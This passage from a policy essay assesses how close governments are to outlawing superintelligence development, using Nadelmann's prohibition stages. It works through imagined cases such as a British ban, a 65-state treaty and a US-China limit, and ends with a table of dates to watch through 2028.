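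One government's proposal would mark the start of stage three, as Britain's did at Vienna in 1815. A conference would be stronger evidence, because a proposal that no other government takes up remains one country's policy. The events in Geneva suggest that the wording of the mandate matters. Governments that agree to "explore", "consider" or "elaborate" have not agreed to negotiate, and an "instrument" may turn out to be a set of recommendations. A majority in favour is good evidence only if the conference decides by vote rather than giving each delegate a veto.

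Stage four requires national laws as well as ratifications. If ratifications were enough, the 1949 convention would qualify. It also requires enforcement, which Brazil's first law against the slave trade lacked. A prosecution would be the clearest sign, but there may never be one if only a few companies could commit the crime and all of them obey the law. In that case, inspectors' reports could be enough, or a company's decision to cancel a training run because the law required it. A statute that avoids the word "ban", as the American drug law of 1914 did, would still count if it would stop someone from building superintelligence.

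Backward movement is easy to miss because withdrawals get less publicity than signing ceremonies. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have all left the landmine treaty since December 2025 because they fear Russia. Russia ratified the nuclear test ban in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. These governments changed their positions on familiar weapons when they felt less safe. A government that had renounced superintelligence would feel similar pressure if it suspected a rival of building it.

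If a government that had banned superintelligence later licensed one company to build it under supervision, that would be backward movement, returning the activity to stage one. A failed bill is not backward movement, because the government never adopted the position the bill proposed.

### Four imagined cases

**Britain enacts a ban alone.** If Parliament passed ControlAI's draft bill in full, the law would ban superintelligence development by both companies and the British government, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Britain's would be the first government to promote a ban abroad, which would begin stage three.

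If Britain banned superintelligence development, stage two would still be incomplete because the United States and China would openly support the industry. The ban would affect a leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California. Britain is a much smaller power in AI than it was in the slave trade, so it would give up less by acting and have less influence on other countries. Denmark's ban on the slave trade might be a better comparison than Britain's.

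**Sixty-five states ratify a ban without the United States and China.** This treaty would pass the one-third mark by one country. If it required criminal penalties, it would resemble stage four on paper, with a convention and matching laws in much of the world. It would be strong evidence of a full stage three but would not meet the test for stage four, because companies could legally continue the work in the two countries where most of it takes place.

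The treaty's effect would depend on which 65 countries joined. If few of them had developers or made essential equipment, it would closely resemble the nuclear ban. If they included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, the members could refuse to supply anyone trying to build superintelligence, which would make the work slower and more expensive for American and Chinese companies. The landmine treaty did a lot of good without the United States, because each country that gave up its mines made its own territory safer. Giving up superintelligence would not protect the 65 countries in this way if a company elsewhere built a system that nobody could control.

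**The United States and China agree on a limit but pass no criminal law.** Suppose each promised not to build superintelligence or let its companies build it, capped the size of training runs, and accepted inspections by the other. If both gave the danger as their reason and kept the promise for a year, stage two would be complete. But this would be an arms control agreement, and stage three would not automatically follow, since neither government would have asked other countries to join or to criminalize the work.

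The agreement between two governments would probably do more to prevent superintelligence than the treaty among 65 others. Nadelmann's stages measure how far governments have gone towards treating an activity as a crime, and an activity at an early stage can still be effectively limited. But agreements between two governments can end quickly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, allAfrica reports.

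The two governments would still be at stage one if they agreed only to slow down, or to set a cap that their companies did not expect to reach for years. They would be regulating the race to superintelligence without renouncing the goal of building it.

**A voluntary pause by all the leading companies** would be the most dramatic of the four cases and might reduce the danger at once. But it would pass none of the tests, because no government would have acted. The companies could resume whenever they liked, and a new competitor could take their place.

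A pause could make a ban easier or harder to win. Governments would find it easier to outlaw work that had already stopped, and companies that had paused might welcome a law that held back their rivals. But legislators might conclude that the industry could govern itself. Competition law generally restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products, so the companies might ask the American government for an exemption. Granting one would be some evidence of movement to the next stage, because the government would be approving the pause, though not requiring it. A law that made the pause compulsory before it ended would be much better evidence.

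### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | What would count as movement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines; end of Guterres's term | A binding agreement that forbids governments and companies to build superintelligence |
| 3 January 2027 | A new US Congress begins, and bills that the old one did not pass lapse | A new bill passes a committee or a chamber |
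| January 2027 | Earliest end of Anthropic's delay in pretraining | A government makes a pause compulsory |
| End of the current session of Parliament | Sobel's bill lapses if Parliament has not passed it | Ministers adopt the bill or introduce their own ban |
| During 2027 | Britain's presidency of the G20 | The British government proposes a treaty to ban superintelligence |
| 23 November 2027 | One year after Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks | A framework that names a kind of system nobody may build |
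| 2028 | Target date for the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva | A binding text, which would show that military powers can accept legal limits on AI |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | The winner has promised to end federal support for building superintelligence |

Reintroducing the Sanders and Casar bill in January would only return it to where it stood in September 2026. Republican sponsors would be a better sign, even if they backed only Casar's narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. That bill would count as a partial ban under the test of whether a law would stop someone, because many researchers expect automated AI research to be the quickest route to superintelligence.

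At the G20, Britain's own proposals will be better evidence than the leaders' final statement. The group works by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so the statement will probably contain only what both can accept. If Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a ban, the campaign would gain its first government sponsor even if the other leaders rejected it. A general statement supporting safe AI would not count as progress under these tests.

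Guterres's deadline has no legal force, and he will have been out of office for almost eleven months when it arrives. His hope for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026 had much stronger backing, including years of formal talks and the support of about half the UN's members, but the governments in Geneva responded by extending their discussions for two years.
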